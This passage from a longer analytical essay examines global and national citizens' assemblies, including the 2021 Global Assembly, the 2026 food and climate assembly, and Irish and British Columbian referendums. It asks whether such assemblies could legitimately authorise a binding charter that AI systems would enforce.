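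Much of what outsiders know about these sessions comes from the 2023 evaluation by Curato and colleagues. They interviewed 48 people, including members, hosts, facilitators and organisers. They also surveyed members before, during and after the assembly, watched sessions, read a sample of transcripts, and analysed the expert committee's minutes and the recorded testimonies. The interviews took place months after the assembly ended and focused on disadvantaged members, so complaints about access may be more common in the interviews than among members as a whole.

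The Global Assembly calls the evaluation team "external". None of the evaluators had made decisions about the project, but their research centre at the University of Canberra was a founding partner. Curato had an advisory role, another evaluator had taken notes in a breakout group, and people who had run the assembly commented on the evaluation's first draft. The team discloses this, writing that external "does not mean disconnected". Such ties would make most people too lenient, so the evaluation's criticisms deserve more trust than its praise.

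### Who set the question

The organisers asked the members how humanity can address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", a question the members had no part in choosing. Ten people known as the Central Circle led the project and had settled on climate as the subject before the lottery. Six of the ten were based in Europe, while about 85 percent of the members came from the Global South.

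It is unclear who decided the final wording of the question. *The Core Assembly process* credits the Knowledge and Wisdom Committee, nine experts chaired by Robert Watson, a former head of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The facilitation guide says only that the committee "informed decisions" about the question. The wording also varies, with "should" on the guide's first page and "can" in the script for the opening session. "Should" makes it a question about what would be right, while "can" makes it one about what is possible. The difference did no obvious harm to an advisory declaration, but anyone who objected to a binding charter would want to know which question the members had answered and who had chosen it.

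Both versions of the question assume there is a crisis. Nearly a third of the members had told recruiters that climate change was not a global crisis, and they could not express that view without rejecting the question's premise.

### What the members heard

The committee also advised on the information booklet and the speakers. The booklet drew mainly on the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity, and other United Nations bodies. Most speakers recorded their testimony in advance. This helped members whose connections failed and let the organisers add subtitles, but nobody could question the speakers. One member wanted to know why a speaker from the Cook Islands had talked only about women artisans. The speaker was not there and answering was not the facilitator's job, so the discussion went no further. Curato and colleagues mention only one plenary in which members could question experts.

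One of the committee's most important decisions was to concentrate on what the world could do in the next five years instead of the next twenty. This left little room for degrowth, the idea that rich economies should deliberately shrink to stay within ecological limits, and the committee set it aside in favour of topics such as "reducing overconsumption". Assembly members also heard much more about cutting emissions than about adapting to a warmer climate, although adaptation is most urgent for the poor countries where many of them lived.

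The evaluators sorted members' statements in the breakout groups into categories from research on environmental politics. The most common view was that governments and new technology could solve climate change while economies kept growing. Many members also spoke about climate justice, and several blamed rich countries for living well at the expense of poor ones. But hardly anybody challenged economic growth or capitalism, and nobody denied climate change outright.

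The committee's minutes had much the same gaps. Curato and colleagues conjecture that the committee's framing may partly explain what was missing from the members' discussions. Other explanations are possible. Some members told the researchers they had known too little about climate change to answer the recruiters' question properly, and a person can doubt that there is a "crisis" without denying that the planet is warming. Some doubters may also have changed their minds after studying the evidence. The organisers could have measured how much the framing mattered by giving half the breakout groups a booklet with a twenty-year horizon.

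The members' own rules may also have discouraged dissent. On 16 October they voted on eleven "conversation principles", which editors had compiled from their suggestions. Most are about listening and honesty, but the first commits members to the "common goal" of taking care of the planet and to building "a new global infrastructure" to bring about the necessary changes. A member who doubted this political programme would have had to argue against the group's own rules.

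The recommendation on ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, shows how the choice of speakers can affect the result. On 21 October the members heard from Jojo Mehta, who runs a campaign to make ecocide a crime. The evaluators list seventeen other testimonies, none of them on ecocide. Criminalising ecocide became one of the Declaration's core recommendations, but the breakout groups the evaluators observed did not look closely at how such a law would work or whether it would be effective. They mostly justified it by appealing to widely accepted principles such as fairness. The proposal may well be good, but the members seem to have approved it after hearing mainly the case for it.

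The members gained more control later. They proposed the topics for the final sessions, which were education, enforcement and the shift to clean energy, and some of them recorded presentations for the others. Five of the eighteen speakers also sat on the committee, but those five testified only after the vote on the first version of the Declaration.

### Pupils and teachers

Members said they learned a great deal, and many had joined to learn. But they often described the assembly as a classroom. They treated facilitators as teachers, and one member from Latin America happily reported that the "teacher" had praised their comments. In some sessions each person answered in turn, which one observer compared to a graded recitation. In others, members read parts of the booklet aloud and then gave their opinions. Some facilitators explained the evidence in their own way, and a few added their own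 values. A member from central Africa trusted only the experts and facilitators and would not accept what other members said.

One facilitator complained that when assembly members were asked what they thought or felt, they kept rephrasing the information booklet. If that was common, it weakens Fishkin's claim that a deliberating sample shows what the whole public would think if it were informed. The members' votes would show roughly what the public might say after reading this booklet, and a committee with different views could have written a different one.

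Members also avoided offending each other. One member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal power station on their home island, but kept quiet because a Chinese member was in the group. The evaluators saw real disagreements, for instance about how fast to phase out coal, but more often members were friendly and didn't examine the trade-offs. The evaluators were not surprised that members chose the most ambitious path for cutting emissions.

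The facilitators had little power over the question, the evidence or the language. Some called the script a "bible" and studied it before each session. Several did not know why they had to read certain questions word for word, or how the members' comments would get into the Declaration. But the Central Circle responded to criticism. When facilitators reported that an online whiteboard was too difficult for people on mobile phones, some groups switched to simple slides.

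### How comments became a Declaration

Notetakers in twenty breakout rooms recorded what the hundred members said, and four editors and a coordinator drafted the Declaration from those comments. They grouped similar comments, turned each group into a statement, and kept a record of which comments had gone into which statement. The members commented on the draft in their breakout rooms, and the editors revised it. The members then voted yes, no or abstain on each statement separately, giving a reason. A statement needed a simple majority to pass.

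The record of comments is a good safeguard because anyone who has it can check whether the editors left something out. But the editors had considerable discretion. The facilitation guide describes their task as arranging members' comments into "distinct streams of consensus", and editors looking for what twenty rooms have in common can easily miss an unusual comment from one room.

Every statement won a majority in the first round of voting. The members may have agreed with one another, since they had already commented on the drafts. But the result would have been the same if the editors had removed everything divisive, or if members had voted yes out of politeness. At the vote, members could only accept or reject the editors' wording, so the results do not show whether a majority would have preferred stronger or weaker wording.

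Voting clause by clause can also produce a text that no member fully supports. If each third of an assembly opposes a different one of three clauses, all three pass with two-thirds support. This hardly matters when the text is only advice, because a government can take the clauses it likes. But if AI systems were to enforce the text as a charter, with every clause binding, the assembly would need a separate vote on the complete text.

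### English in the middle

Members spoke at least thirteen languages, and 64 percent needed a translator. Discussion went through English. When a member from rural China spoke, for example, a translator put the comment into English for the facilitator and the notetaker. Other translators then put it into the other members' languages. The booklet and the scripts were also first written in English, and organisers chose hosts, facilitators and notetakers partly for how well they knew English.

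The quality of translation varied widely. Some translators explained unfamiliar ideas well, while others struggled with technical terms. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that a Hindi speaker's translator was giving opinions the speaker had not expressed. An evaluator saw translators who were short of time reduce members' long speeches to a sentence. Such a summary tends to keep the speaker's conclusion but lose the reasons other members would need to be persuaded.

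English speakers seemed more confident and appeared to dominate the discussion. In one session after the Glasgow conference, members had to compare its results with their Declaration, using a spreadsheet with automatic translations. An English-speaking member who had followed the conference in the English-language press objected. Others in the group came from countries where the media had barely covered it and were seeing the material for the first time. The facilitator gave everyone more time.

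Members who depended on translators often had other difficulties. Many had unreliable internet connections, and some travelled at night to find electricity. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to meet her host and translator in the next village, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Every member received the same $600, but those who had to buy equipment or pay for a safe place to connect had much less of it left.

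The organisers acknowledged that using English had deepened inequalities between members. A member of the Central Circle said the materials were mostly text because text was much easier to translate than graphs, comics or animations, and because the organisers had no time to discuss other ways of learning. Curato and colleagues recommend common standards and training for translators, and some sessions for members who share a language.

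### How a mistranslation could change a binding clause

Suppose an assembly on the AI charter works in the same way, and a French-speaking member says, "Un humain doit contrôler chaque décision de tir." The verb *contrôler* often means "check", as when an inspector checks tickets. She means that an AI system may decide to fire a weapon as long as a person reviews the decision. Her translator translates this as "A human must control every decision to fire", and the editors make it a clause of the charter.

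The English clause means that a machine may never make the decision. When the clause is translated back into French with the verb *contrôler*, the member recognises her own sentence and votes for it. The English-speaking members also vote for it, so the record shows everyone in agreement even though they have approved two different rules.

The AI systems would have to enforce one of the two rules. The charter could settle which one by naming English as the authoritative language, as some treaties do, but the French-speaking members would still have approved the other. Having a second translator put the French back into English, a common way to catch errors, might not help because *contrôler* could easily become "control" again. A better test would be to ask all members, in their own languages, whether the clause allows a drone to fire if an officer reviews the decision a second later. Different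 answers would reveal the problem before the vote.

Even careful translators would probably make some mistakes. A charter of 20 clauses in thirteen languages needs 240 translated clauses if English is the original. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of differing in meaning from the English, the chance of at least one discrepancy would be

$$1-0.99^{240}\approx 0.91.$$

The 1 percent is only an assumption, and many discrepancies would be trivial. But nobody would know in advance which ones were.

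The Treaty of Waitangi shows how long a discrepancy between two language versions can last. The British Crown and Māori chiefs signed it in 1840. In the English text, the chiefs gave up sovereignty; in the Māori text, which most of them signed, they gave up *kāwanatanga*, or governance, and kept full authority over their lands. New Zealanders still disagree about what the chiefs authorized. Since 1975 a tribunal has heard Māori claims that the Crown has breached the treaty, and governments have settled many claims and paid compensation. Under a permanent charter, nobody would have the power to correct the text in this way.

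### Compared with what?

Dryzek, a co-author of the 2011 proposal for a global assembly, wrote the foreword to the evaluation. He accepts its main criticisms, including those about language and the absence of views that challenge mainstream thinking. But he thinks it is unfair to compare the assembly only with an ideal. He says the existing ways for ordinary people to take part in global decisions are all "highly problematic". The United Nations consulted citizens before it adopted its Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, but he calls those consultations "haphazard and largely inconsequential". Campaign groups do valuable work at international meetings, but their members do not resemble the world's population, and organisations from the Global North dominate.

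Dryzek works at the same Canberra centre as the lead evaluator and has an obvious interest in the idea's success, but his comparison is fair. An open consultation mostly attracts people who already care about the subject, whereas the Global Assembly brought in people who had never thought about climate policy and paid them to study it for eleven weeks. It was probably a better source of advice than anything else the United Nations had at the time.

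The comparison cannot show more than that, because none of those alternatives gives anyone permanent authority either. Dryzek also compares the assembly to the League of Nations, whose faults taught the founders of the United Nations how to design something better. This is a strong reason to hold a second and a third global assembly and to keep early ones from making permanent decisions.

### What COP26 did with the Declaration

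The assembly had some access to COP26. Alok Sharma, the British minister who presided over the conference, addressed the members two weeks before it began, and the organisers delivered the Declaration there. But no government had commissioned the assembly or was obliged to respond to the Declaration, and the organisers had no agreement with anyone on how negotiators would use it.

Governments then negotiated the Glasgow Climate Pact among themselves. At the last moment they weakened a commitment on coal power from "phase out" to "phase down". In December the assembly's members watched a recording of the plenary that approved the change. Two of the experts who spoke to them after the conference testified about its failure.

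Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly made itself a "potential player" in climate politics but also showed how difficult it is to influence international negotiations. They found the clearest effects in members' own lives and in media attention to the assembly. They also criticise the organisers for shifting their aims. According to the assembly's website, its purpose was to influence COP26, while other documents described a three-year plan or a new model of global decision-making. An assembly that fails at the first aim can still contribute to the others, but outsiders need to know beforehand what authority it claims.

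### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

The Brazilian government supported the second worldwide assembly. A coalition of about 40 organisations launched the project in September 2025, and the government planned to put it "at the heart of COP30", the climate conference it was about to host, according to a press release quoted by Mehr Demokratie. But the members, who were chosen by lottery, first met after the conference, on 17 January 2026, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). They finished on 14 March after 42 hours of discussion, compared with 68 in 2021.

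Brazil's involvement also affected the choice of subject. The Global Citizens' Assembly says it chose the governance of food systems partly because Brazil is a major food producer and looks after important ecosystems. This was a sensible way to link the assembly to the government it hoped to influence, but it also meant that the interests of one large exporter of beef and soybeans helped determine what people from sixty countries would discuss.

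The question was an improvement on the 2021 one, which had assumed a crisis. Members were asked "what changes, if any" people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. The words "if any" allowed them to answer that nothing should change. The web page that presents the results, the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, leaves those words out of the version under its title, "what needs to change", and quotes the actual question only further down.

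According to the organisers' page on global assemblies, the members began with their own experience and the experts' evidence, compared possible futures, and then drafted recommendations. Before drafting, they were to consider who would gain and lose from each approach and how to reduce the harm. This step responds directly to one of the main weaknesses of the 2021 assembly, though its designers wrote the description. The organisers also say they wanted better understanding rather than a forced consensus.

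The result was a list of 22 Calls to Action. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* says that members "reached consensus" on them and describes them as a roadmap for policymakers. Wilson gives 85 percent as the minimum support for each call, so "consensus" here must allow for some dissent. At 85 percent, about sixteen of the 105 members would not have supported a call, and they would have good reason to protest if a binding text described the vote as consensus.

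After the members had finished, the organisers went on interpreting what they had said. The Iswe Foundation used the calls as the basis for a series of reports on farming, cities, health and identity. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Food + Climate + Farming Deep Dive* combines the calls with an analysis of more than 7,000 other participatory processes, the findings of local assemblies and conversations with experts. These other sources may make the reports more useful to policymakers, but the 105 members approved only the calls, and a reader could easily mistake a conclusion from another source for a decision of the assembly.

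### From the Citizens' Track to COP31

During COP30, the Brazilian presidency launched a Citizens' Track, which was supposed to connect thousands of local assemblies to a permanent global one. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) announced that ordinary citizens would have a "direct, formal role" in international climate policy for the first time. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead*, the organisers' notice for the launch event, said more modestly that the presidency would invite the assembly to report back at the next Bonn talks and at COP31, but an invitation to report does not oblige anyone to act on the report.

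The organisers' later statements are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the assembly has a formal role. In *Why the COP process needs a Citizens' Track*, which the Global Citizens' Assembly published after the launch, they argue that the conferences still need a formal track for citizens and call the assembly a first step towards one. Brazil could support the idea during its presidency, but a host country cannot by itself give a new body powers over negotiations between nearly 200 governments.

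Community Organisers (2026), a British charity that supports local assemblies, reports that Iswe and its partners presented the 22 Calls at London Climate Action Week, before COP31. The assembly's organisers had described the year after COP30 in Belém, Brazil, as a path to COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, where they hoped citizens would help shape the decisions.

COP31 opened on 9 November 2026 with a day devoted to food, agriculture and health (Eze, 2026, *COP31 Opens in Turkiye With Call to World Leaders*). This was a very good opportunity for an assembly on food and climate, but there is no known formal use of the 22 Calls at COP31. Delegates may have read them or borrowed ideas without saying so, but such influence would be hard to trace and would not give the assembly any recognised authority.

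Governments had little success with their own proposals either. They were negotiating a cover decision, the general political statement that often concludes these conferences. A draft dated 16 November, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), opens by praising countries that had submitted new climate plans and does not mention the assembly in those opening paragraphs. The talks ran into overtime and ended on 22 November without agreement on the decision. According to Common Dreams' *'COP31 Was a Colossal Failure'* (2026), the European Union, Panama and small island states were among those that rejected the final proposal, and the Irish minister objected that it did not mention fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also reports that the conference failed to agree on its "pact".

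This failure makes COP31 a poor test of how persuasive the 22 Calls were, because no recommendation could have entered a text that governments never adopted. It also shows how hard it would be to give a global assembly authority through these conferences. They normally decide by consensus, so a few governments could block a formal role for citizens, just as they can block wording about oil.

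## What happened when assemblies' proposals reached constitutions and voters

No government had promised to act on what the global assemblies recommended, and no electorate voted on it. In British Columbia and Ireland, legislatures set up citizens' assemblies, and several of their proposals went to a referendum. These are the nearest cases to an assembly authorizing something lasting. They also make it possible to compare what a deliberating sample decided with what the whole electorate decided afterwards, which nobody can yet do for the world.

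### One proposal and two referendums in British Columbia

British Columbia's government set up the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform with the provincial legislature's approval. Its 160 members were 158 people chosen in the main draw and two Indigenous members whom the organisers added. They met from January to November 2004, held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions.

The province used first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat. The members voted 146 to 7 to recommend replacing it with the single transferable vote (STV), in which each district has several seats and voters rank the candidates. If a voter's first choice has no chance of winning, or has more votes than needed to win, some or all of that vote passes to the next choice.

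The assembly's members had no power to adopt its proposal. According to Participedia, voters had the final say, but the legislature set the threshold for approval. According to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005), the result would bind the government only if at least 60 percent of valid votes were in favour and the proposal won a majority in at least 48 of the 79 electoral districts.

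In May 2005, STV won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.7 percent of the vote. The government was free to introduce it anyway, but chose to hold a second referendum in 2009. Support fell to 39.1 percent, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2005, 2009, 2018 electoral referenda*. The province kept first past the post, and voters rejected proportional representation again in 2018, in a referendum that did not come from a citizens' assembly.

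Support for the same proposal fell by almost 19 points between 2005 and 2009, and a change in the ballot question may explain some of the fall. In 2005 voters answered yes or no to changing to the system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly", while in 2009 they chose between the old system and the new one. By 2009 voters had also seen a map of the large districts that STV required, and the government had paid for campaigns on both sides. The members could not reply to the new objections or revise their plan as a body, because the assembly had disbanded after submitting its report in December 2004.

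If the assembly's vote had been final, the province would have adopted STV without a referendum, and by 2009 a large majority might have wanted to drop it. They might also have grown to like it, since nobody voting in 2009 had used it in a provincial election for half a century. The province could still have changed it back, because ordinary provincial law sets the electoral system.

### How Ireland's proposals became amendments

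Ireland has gone further than any other country in linking assemblies to constitutional change. Amending its constitution requires a bill to pass both houses of parliament and then win a simple majority in a referendum. Since 2012, parliament has several times asked a mini-public for recommendations before starting this process.

The Constitutional Convention of 2012–2014 and the Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 each had 99 members and a chair. The Convention's members included 33 politicians, while the Assembly's were all citizens chosen by lottery. Both bodies could only recommend changes, although the government had to respond formally. Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, found that 28 of the two bodies' recommendations would have required a constitutional amendment and that only three of these led to one.

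The first was same-sex marriage. In 2011, two parties that disagreed about it formed a coalition and referred the question to the Convention, where 79 percent voted in favour. In the May 2015 referendum, 62 percent of voters approved it.

On the same day, 73.1 percent of voters rejected a proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. The Convention had narrowly recommended a lower age. Accounts of the Irish model tend to omit this referendum. The Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy*, for instance, counts the marriage referendum as the first on a mini-public's recommendation and the 2018 abortion referendum as the second.

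Voters approved a different blasphemy amendment from the one the Convention had recommended. The constitution made blasphemy an offence, and 61 percent of the Convention's members voted against keeping the offence as it was. But 53 percent wanted to replace it with a ban on inciting religious hatred, and 38 percent wanted to remove it altogether. In October 2018 the government asked voters to remove the offence without replacing it, and about 65 percent approved.

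Ireland's abortion referendum of May 2018 is the most famous success. Since 1983 the Eighth Amendment had protected the right to life of the unborn, in effect a near-total ban on abortion. In the assembly, 64 percent of members voted to allow abortion for any reason, and 66 percent of voters then approved the amendment that made this possible. Glennon (2024) calls this "a striking correlation" in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*.

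The match is less exact than it looks, because the two percentages come from votes on different questions. In the assembly, 64 percent supported a particular law. The referendum was about removing the Eighth Amendment and letting parliament legislate. The assembly's nearest vote to that, on a clause giving parliament explicit authority over the matter, passed with 57 percent. The nine-point gap is still small, and the assembly was on the winning side. But when an assembly holds several votes on related questions, there is a good chance that one of them will be close to the referendum result.

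It is also hard to tell how much the assemblies contributed to these victories. Doyle and Walsh, who both served on the assembly's expert advisory group, think recommendations led to amendments when the public was already interested in a change and the parliamentary majority had no deep commitment against it. If so, the assembly may have helped politicians act on a shift in opinion that had already happened. Doyle and Walsh also cite research showing that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for the abortion amendment. The assembly may have persuaded them, or people who wanted reform may have followed the process more closely.

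### The defeats of 2024

Parliament established a third mini-public, the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, by resolution in July 2019. It again had a chair and 99 members chosen by lottery. Most of its meetings took place online because of the pandemic. In April 2021 the members agreed on 45 recommendations, three of which would have changed the constitution.

Two of these led to referendums. One was to extend the constitution's protection of the family beyond families based on marriage. Members approved it by 87 votes to 1, according to the *Report of the Citizens’ Assembly on Gender Equality* (2023). The other concerned Article 41.2, which says that a woman's "life within the home" supports the common good and that the state shall try to ensure mothers do not have to neglect their "duties in the home" to earn money. Members voted 84 to 5 for change and 75 to 14 for replacing the article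 with a gender-neutral one about care. Seventeen then preferred a replacement that would recognise the value of care, while 72 wanted one that would oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community.

The report also explains why the majorities were so large. Before the final vote, members had discussed drafts of each question, amended them and voted on whether to include them on the ballot, so a proposal with little support would not have reached it. On care, 71 percent had already asked for stronger wording before the lawyers drafted the option that won. The final figures therefore show where members stood after negotiating with each other, and overstate how one-sided opinion was when the discussion began.

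A committee of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, drafted precise wording and asked for a referendum in 2023, according to the parliament's *Joint Committee on Gender Equality publishes final report* (2022). The committee kept the state's obligation to take reasonable measures. The government replaced this with a clause under which the state would "strive to support" only the care that family members give one another. It also proposed to recognise families based on "other durable relationships" besides marriage. An opinion article in The Irish Times (2024) complained that the government had pushed its wording through parliament with a time limit that prevented amendments.

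Voters rejected both proposals on 8 March 2024. Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ (2024), reported that 67.7 percent voted No on the family amendment and 73.9 percent on the care amendment, the highest No vote in any Irish referendum. The care amendment lost in all 39 constituencies. Gallagher (2024) wrote in *Post referendum reflections* that the margin surprised everyone. Nearly all the parties in parliament had called for a Yes vote, although he thought many did so without enthusiasm.

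### Did the wording make the difference?

Defenders of assemblies can rightly say that voters never had a chance to vote on the assembly's proposal on care. Dobbs (2024), in *Women and the Constitutional Politics of Care in Ireland*, found two main objections among politicians and civil society groups that might have been expected to support reform. Some objected that the new text did little more than the old one and still left care to families, which in practice means mostly women. This made disability campaigners especially angry. Others said that nobody knew what the change would do.

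The exit poll in Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) makes it possible to estimate how much the weaker wording mattered. Interviewers questioned 3,557 people leaving 185 polling stations. The reasons that people gave for voting No on care were:

- a lack of clarity or information (25 percent)
- no need for change (16 percent)
- problems with the wording (12 percent)
- the reduced responsibility of the state (8 percent)
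- the effect on carers and people who need care (7 percent)
- distrust of the government, or protest (6 percent)
- protecting the role of mothers and women (6 percent)
- the rights of disabled people (5 percent)

The assembly's stronger clause would have appealed most to people worried about the state's responsibility, carers or disabled people. They add up to at most 20 percent of No voters. If all of them had switched to Yes and nobody had switched the other way, support would have been

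$$26.1+0.20\times 73.9\approx 40.9 \text{ percent}.$$

Adding everyone who complained about the wording would raise this to just under 50. The assembly's version could therefore have passed only if it had also won over many of those who found the proposal unclear, without losing people who liked the weaker version. That is possible, particularly if the government had published draft legislation alongside it, but it seems unlikely.

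The family proposal is a better test because the government's version was closer to what the assembly had asked for. Members wanted the constitution to protect "forms of family life beyond the marital family", and the amendment would have done so. Of the 88 members who voted, 87 supported the principle, but fewer than a third of referendum voters supported the amendment.

The most common complaint was again vagueness. In the Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), 38 percent of No voters said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined and open to interpretation. The commission thinks people were uncertain because the government had not defined the phrase in a bill or explained how tax, welfare, inheritance and immigration law would change. But the assembly's recommendation did not define the new kinds of family either. Its members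 had approved a principle, which is easier to agree on than a clause that courts will have to apply. An assembly on an AI charter would need to see how the clauses would apply to difficult cases, then vote on the clauses themselves.

Low turnout also complicates the comparison, because an assembly includes people who would not have voted. Turnout was 44 percent in 2024, compared with 61 percent for the marriage referendum and 64 percent for the abortion one. Only about 30 percent of registered voters voted against the family amendment, and 14 percent voted for it. Non-voters would have had to favour the amendment by about 64 to 36 for the whole electorate to be evenly split, and that would still be far from the near-unanimity in the assembly.

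Nearly three years also passed between the assembly's vote and the referendum, and the government became less popular. Among voters asked about its performance, 54 percent thought it had done a poor job over the previous four years. But only 6 or 7 percent of No voters gave distrust or protest as their reason. The public also linked the two proposals so closely that, according to Gallagher, the correlation between their Yes votes across the country was 0.96. Some voters may have turned against one because they disliked the other.

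The exit poll is also good evidence that refusals can distort a sample. It put support for the family amendment at 41 percent, but the official result was 32 percent. Ipsos B&A ruled out sampling error and interviewer error, and concluded that No voters had probably been more likely to refuse an interview. Such people may also have been more reluctant to give up several weekends to an assembly on gender equality. Quotas for age, sex and region would not have helped, because the voters polled already had roughly the expected mix. A bias of nine points would explain only a small part of the gap in 2024, but it would be enough to reverse a close vote.

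The referendum doesn't refute Fishkin's claim about informed opinion, because most Irish voters had not studied the question. Only 31 percent of those who voted No on the family amendment rated their own understanding at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 45 percent of those who voted Yes. Nobody can check whether the whole country would have agreed with the assembly after seven online meetings with experts, and the people who would have had to live under the amendment rejected it.

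They were not deferring to the assembly either. Only 47 percent of voters in the exit poll knew that an assembly on gender equality had taken place. Yes voters were more likely to know, as in the abortion referendum.

The assembly's members did at least agree with an earlier group. In 2013 the Constitutional Convention voted on how far the state should go in supporting carers, using a scale from 1 ("endeavour to support") to 5 ("shall support"). *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* reports in its notes that about 77 percent chose 3 ("provide a reasonable level of support") or higher. Eight years later, 81 percent of the assembly's members chose the stronger duty. The questions differed and a third of the Convention's members were politicians, but this is the closest anyone has come to repeating a constitutional assembly. It suggests that the result did not depend on who was selected,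 which makes it harder to attribute the gap between the assembly and the electorate to chance in the lottery.

### Assembly majorities and popular majorities

| Proposal and year of the popular vote | Yes in the assembly (%) | Yes among voters (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, STV (2005) | 95 | 57.7 | Missed the 60% threshold |
| British Columbia, STV (2009) | 95, in the 2004 vote | 39.1 | Rejected |
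| Ireland, same-sex marriage (2015) | 79 | 62 | Adopted |
| Ireland, age of presidential candidates (2015) | Narrow majority for a lower age | 26.9 | Rejected |
| Ireland, abortion (2018) | 57 for the constitutional change, 64 for access without restriction as to reasons | 66 | Adopted |
| Ireland, blasphemy (2018) | 38 for removal alone | 65 | Adopted |
| Ireland, family (2024) | 99 | 32.3 | Rejected |
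| Ireland, care (2024) | 81, for a stronger duty than the one on the ballot | 26.1 | Rejected |

The size of an assembly's majority was a poor guide to the popular vote. The three proposals with the most support among members (family, STV and care) all failed, while the abortion amendment passed although it had divided its assembly much more. Eight votes in two places, two of them on the same proposal, are too few to establish that large assembly majorities predict defeat. Proposals that burden nobody may win nearly all members' support but little enthusiasm from voters, or the pattern may be a coincidence.

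But the table weakens the case for one safeguard, requiring a large majority. The earlier calculations showed that this protects well against an unlucky draw. If these assemblies had been able to change the law themselves with 67 percent of their votes, they would have introduced same-sex marriage, as the voters did, but also STV and both of the 2024 proposals, and the abortion amendment would have failed. Raising the requirement to 85 percent would have let through only STV and the family proposal, neither of which passed a referendum. A high threshold is still worth having, but it cannot correct for a difference between people who have deliberated and people who haven't, because deliberation may have moved nearly all the members in the same direction.

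### Parliaments that stopped or ignored a proposal

In Iceland and France, the proposals failed before voters had a chance to give a binding answer.

Iceland tried to adopt a new constitution after its banks collapsed in 2008. Under a 2010 law, organisers drew 950 people at random from the national register, and they spent one day in November discussing the values the constitution should express. Voters elected a separate group of 25 people to write it. The Supreme Court annulled that election over faults in how officials had run it, and parliament then appointed nearly all the same people to a Constitutional Council. The council approved its draft unanimously in July 2011.

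In Iceland's advisory referendum of October 2012, 67 percent of voters said the draft should be the basis of a new constitution, on a turnout of about 49 percent. The lottery-chosen forum had contributed ideas at the start, but voters were mostly judging the work of an elected body. Even with voters' support, the constitution could change only if parliament passed the amendment, a general election followed and the new parliament passed the same text again. Opponents delayed the bill, parliament never took a final vote before the election of April 2013, and the parties that won had little interest in reviving it.

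France's climate convention had a more powerful sponsor, President Emmanuel Macron, who promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three, including an addition to the preamble of the constitution. He agreed to a referendum on another, which would have added a statement to Article 1 that the Republic "guarantees" the preservation of biodiversity and the environment and fights climate change.

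Before the president can call such a referendum, both houses of parliament have to pass identical wording. The National Assembly approved the word "guarantees" in March 2021. The Senate, where the right had a majority, twice voted for weaker wording because it feared that "guarantees" would give the environment priority over other constitutional principles and expose the state to lawsuits. The government abandoned the amendment in July 2021.

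The quarrel was much like the one in Ireland, where, according to press reports that Dobbs cites, officials worried that a firm duty to support care would let courts decide how much the state had to spend. In both countries, assembly members had chosen a strong verb, and politicians who would have to deal with the consequences wanted a weaker one. Because assembly members do not have to find the money or defend the lawsuits, they are freer to say what they think is right, but they also have less reason to consider those consequences. The choice of verb would matter even more in a charter that AI systems enforced exactly as written, where no later court could soften it.

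Mongolia comes closest to giving a random sample a fixed place in constitutional amendment. A 2017 law requires a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution. In April of that year, 669 randomly selected citizens spent a weekend in the government palace in Ulaanbaatar discussing proposals such as a second chamber of parliament. Support for the second chamber fell from about 61 percent before the discussions to about 30 percent afterward. The amendments parliament passed in November 2019 did not include it. Parliament held another deliberative poll before amending the constitution again in 2023.

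The requirement seems to have had some influence, because an idea that had looked popular lost support once people had studied it. Legally, though, the poll is only a step that parliament must complete. Parliament chooses the proposals, reads the results and decides, by a three-quarters majority of its members, what to adopt. There was no referendum, so the Mongolian case doesn't show whether the wider public agreed with the participants. Parliament imposed the requirement on itself by an ordinary law, which it can repeal.

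### What a world assembly would lack

None of these bodies had final constitutional power. Voters had it in Ireland, parliament had it in Iceland and Mongolia, and France required approval from both houses and then the voters. In British Columbia, the legislature had agreed to be bound by the result if enough voters said yes. Doyle and Walsh observe that the vast majority of national constitutions likewise require an amendment to have the consent of the legislative majority and at least one other actor, such as the voters or the states of a federation. No country has let an assembly replace these steps, though one can come before them.

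Everything that passed also stayed open to change. Ireland's votes on abortion are the clearest example. In 1983, about 67 percent of voters chose to add the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, and in 2018 about 66 percent chose to remove it. Nobody under 52 in 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983. If the 1983 majority had been able to make its decision permanent, the 2018 majority could not have reversed it.

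Irish voters can also reverse the defeats whenever parliament puts the question to them again. CEDAW (2025), the United Nations committee on discrimination against women, asked Ireland to consult the public, find new wording for Article 41.2 and hold another referendum. That referendum may take a long time to happen, since according to The Journal the opposition parties that had promised a second vote dropped the promise after the result.

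National assemblies worked inside countries that already had an electorate and a parliament. When the Irish government changed the assembly's wording, opposition politicians could object in parliament and newspapers could compare the two versions. The referendum showed that the members' view was far from the public's before any change was made to the constitution. Without that vote, anyone who saw that a representative sample had met for more than a year and backed the family proposal by 87 to 1 would probably have concluded that Ireland wanted the amendment.

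A world assembly would produce the same kind of evidence with nothing to check it against. Its 85 or 95 percent majorities could be a good estimate of what humanity would accept, as the assembly vote on marriage roughly was in Ireland, or as misleading as the one on the family. Ordinary people in several countries have done serious work on constitutional questions, which is a good reason to let a global assembly draft proposals. But none of the national assemblies decided alone, so their record cannot support letting a global one do so.

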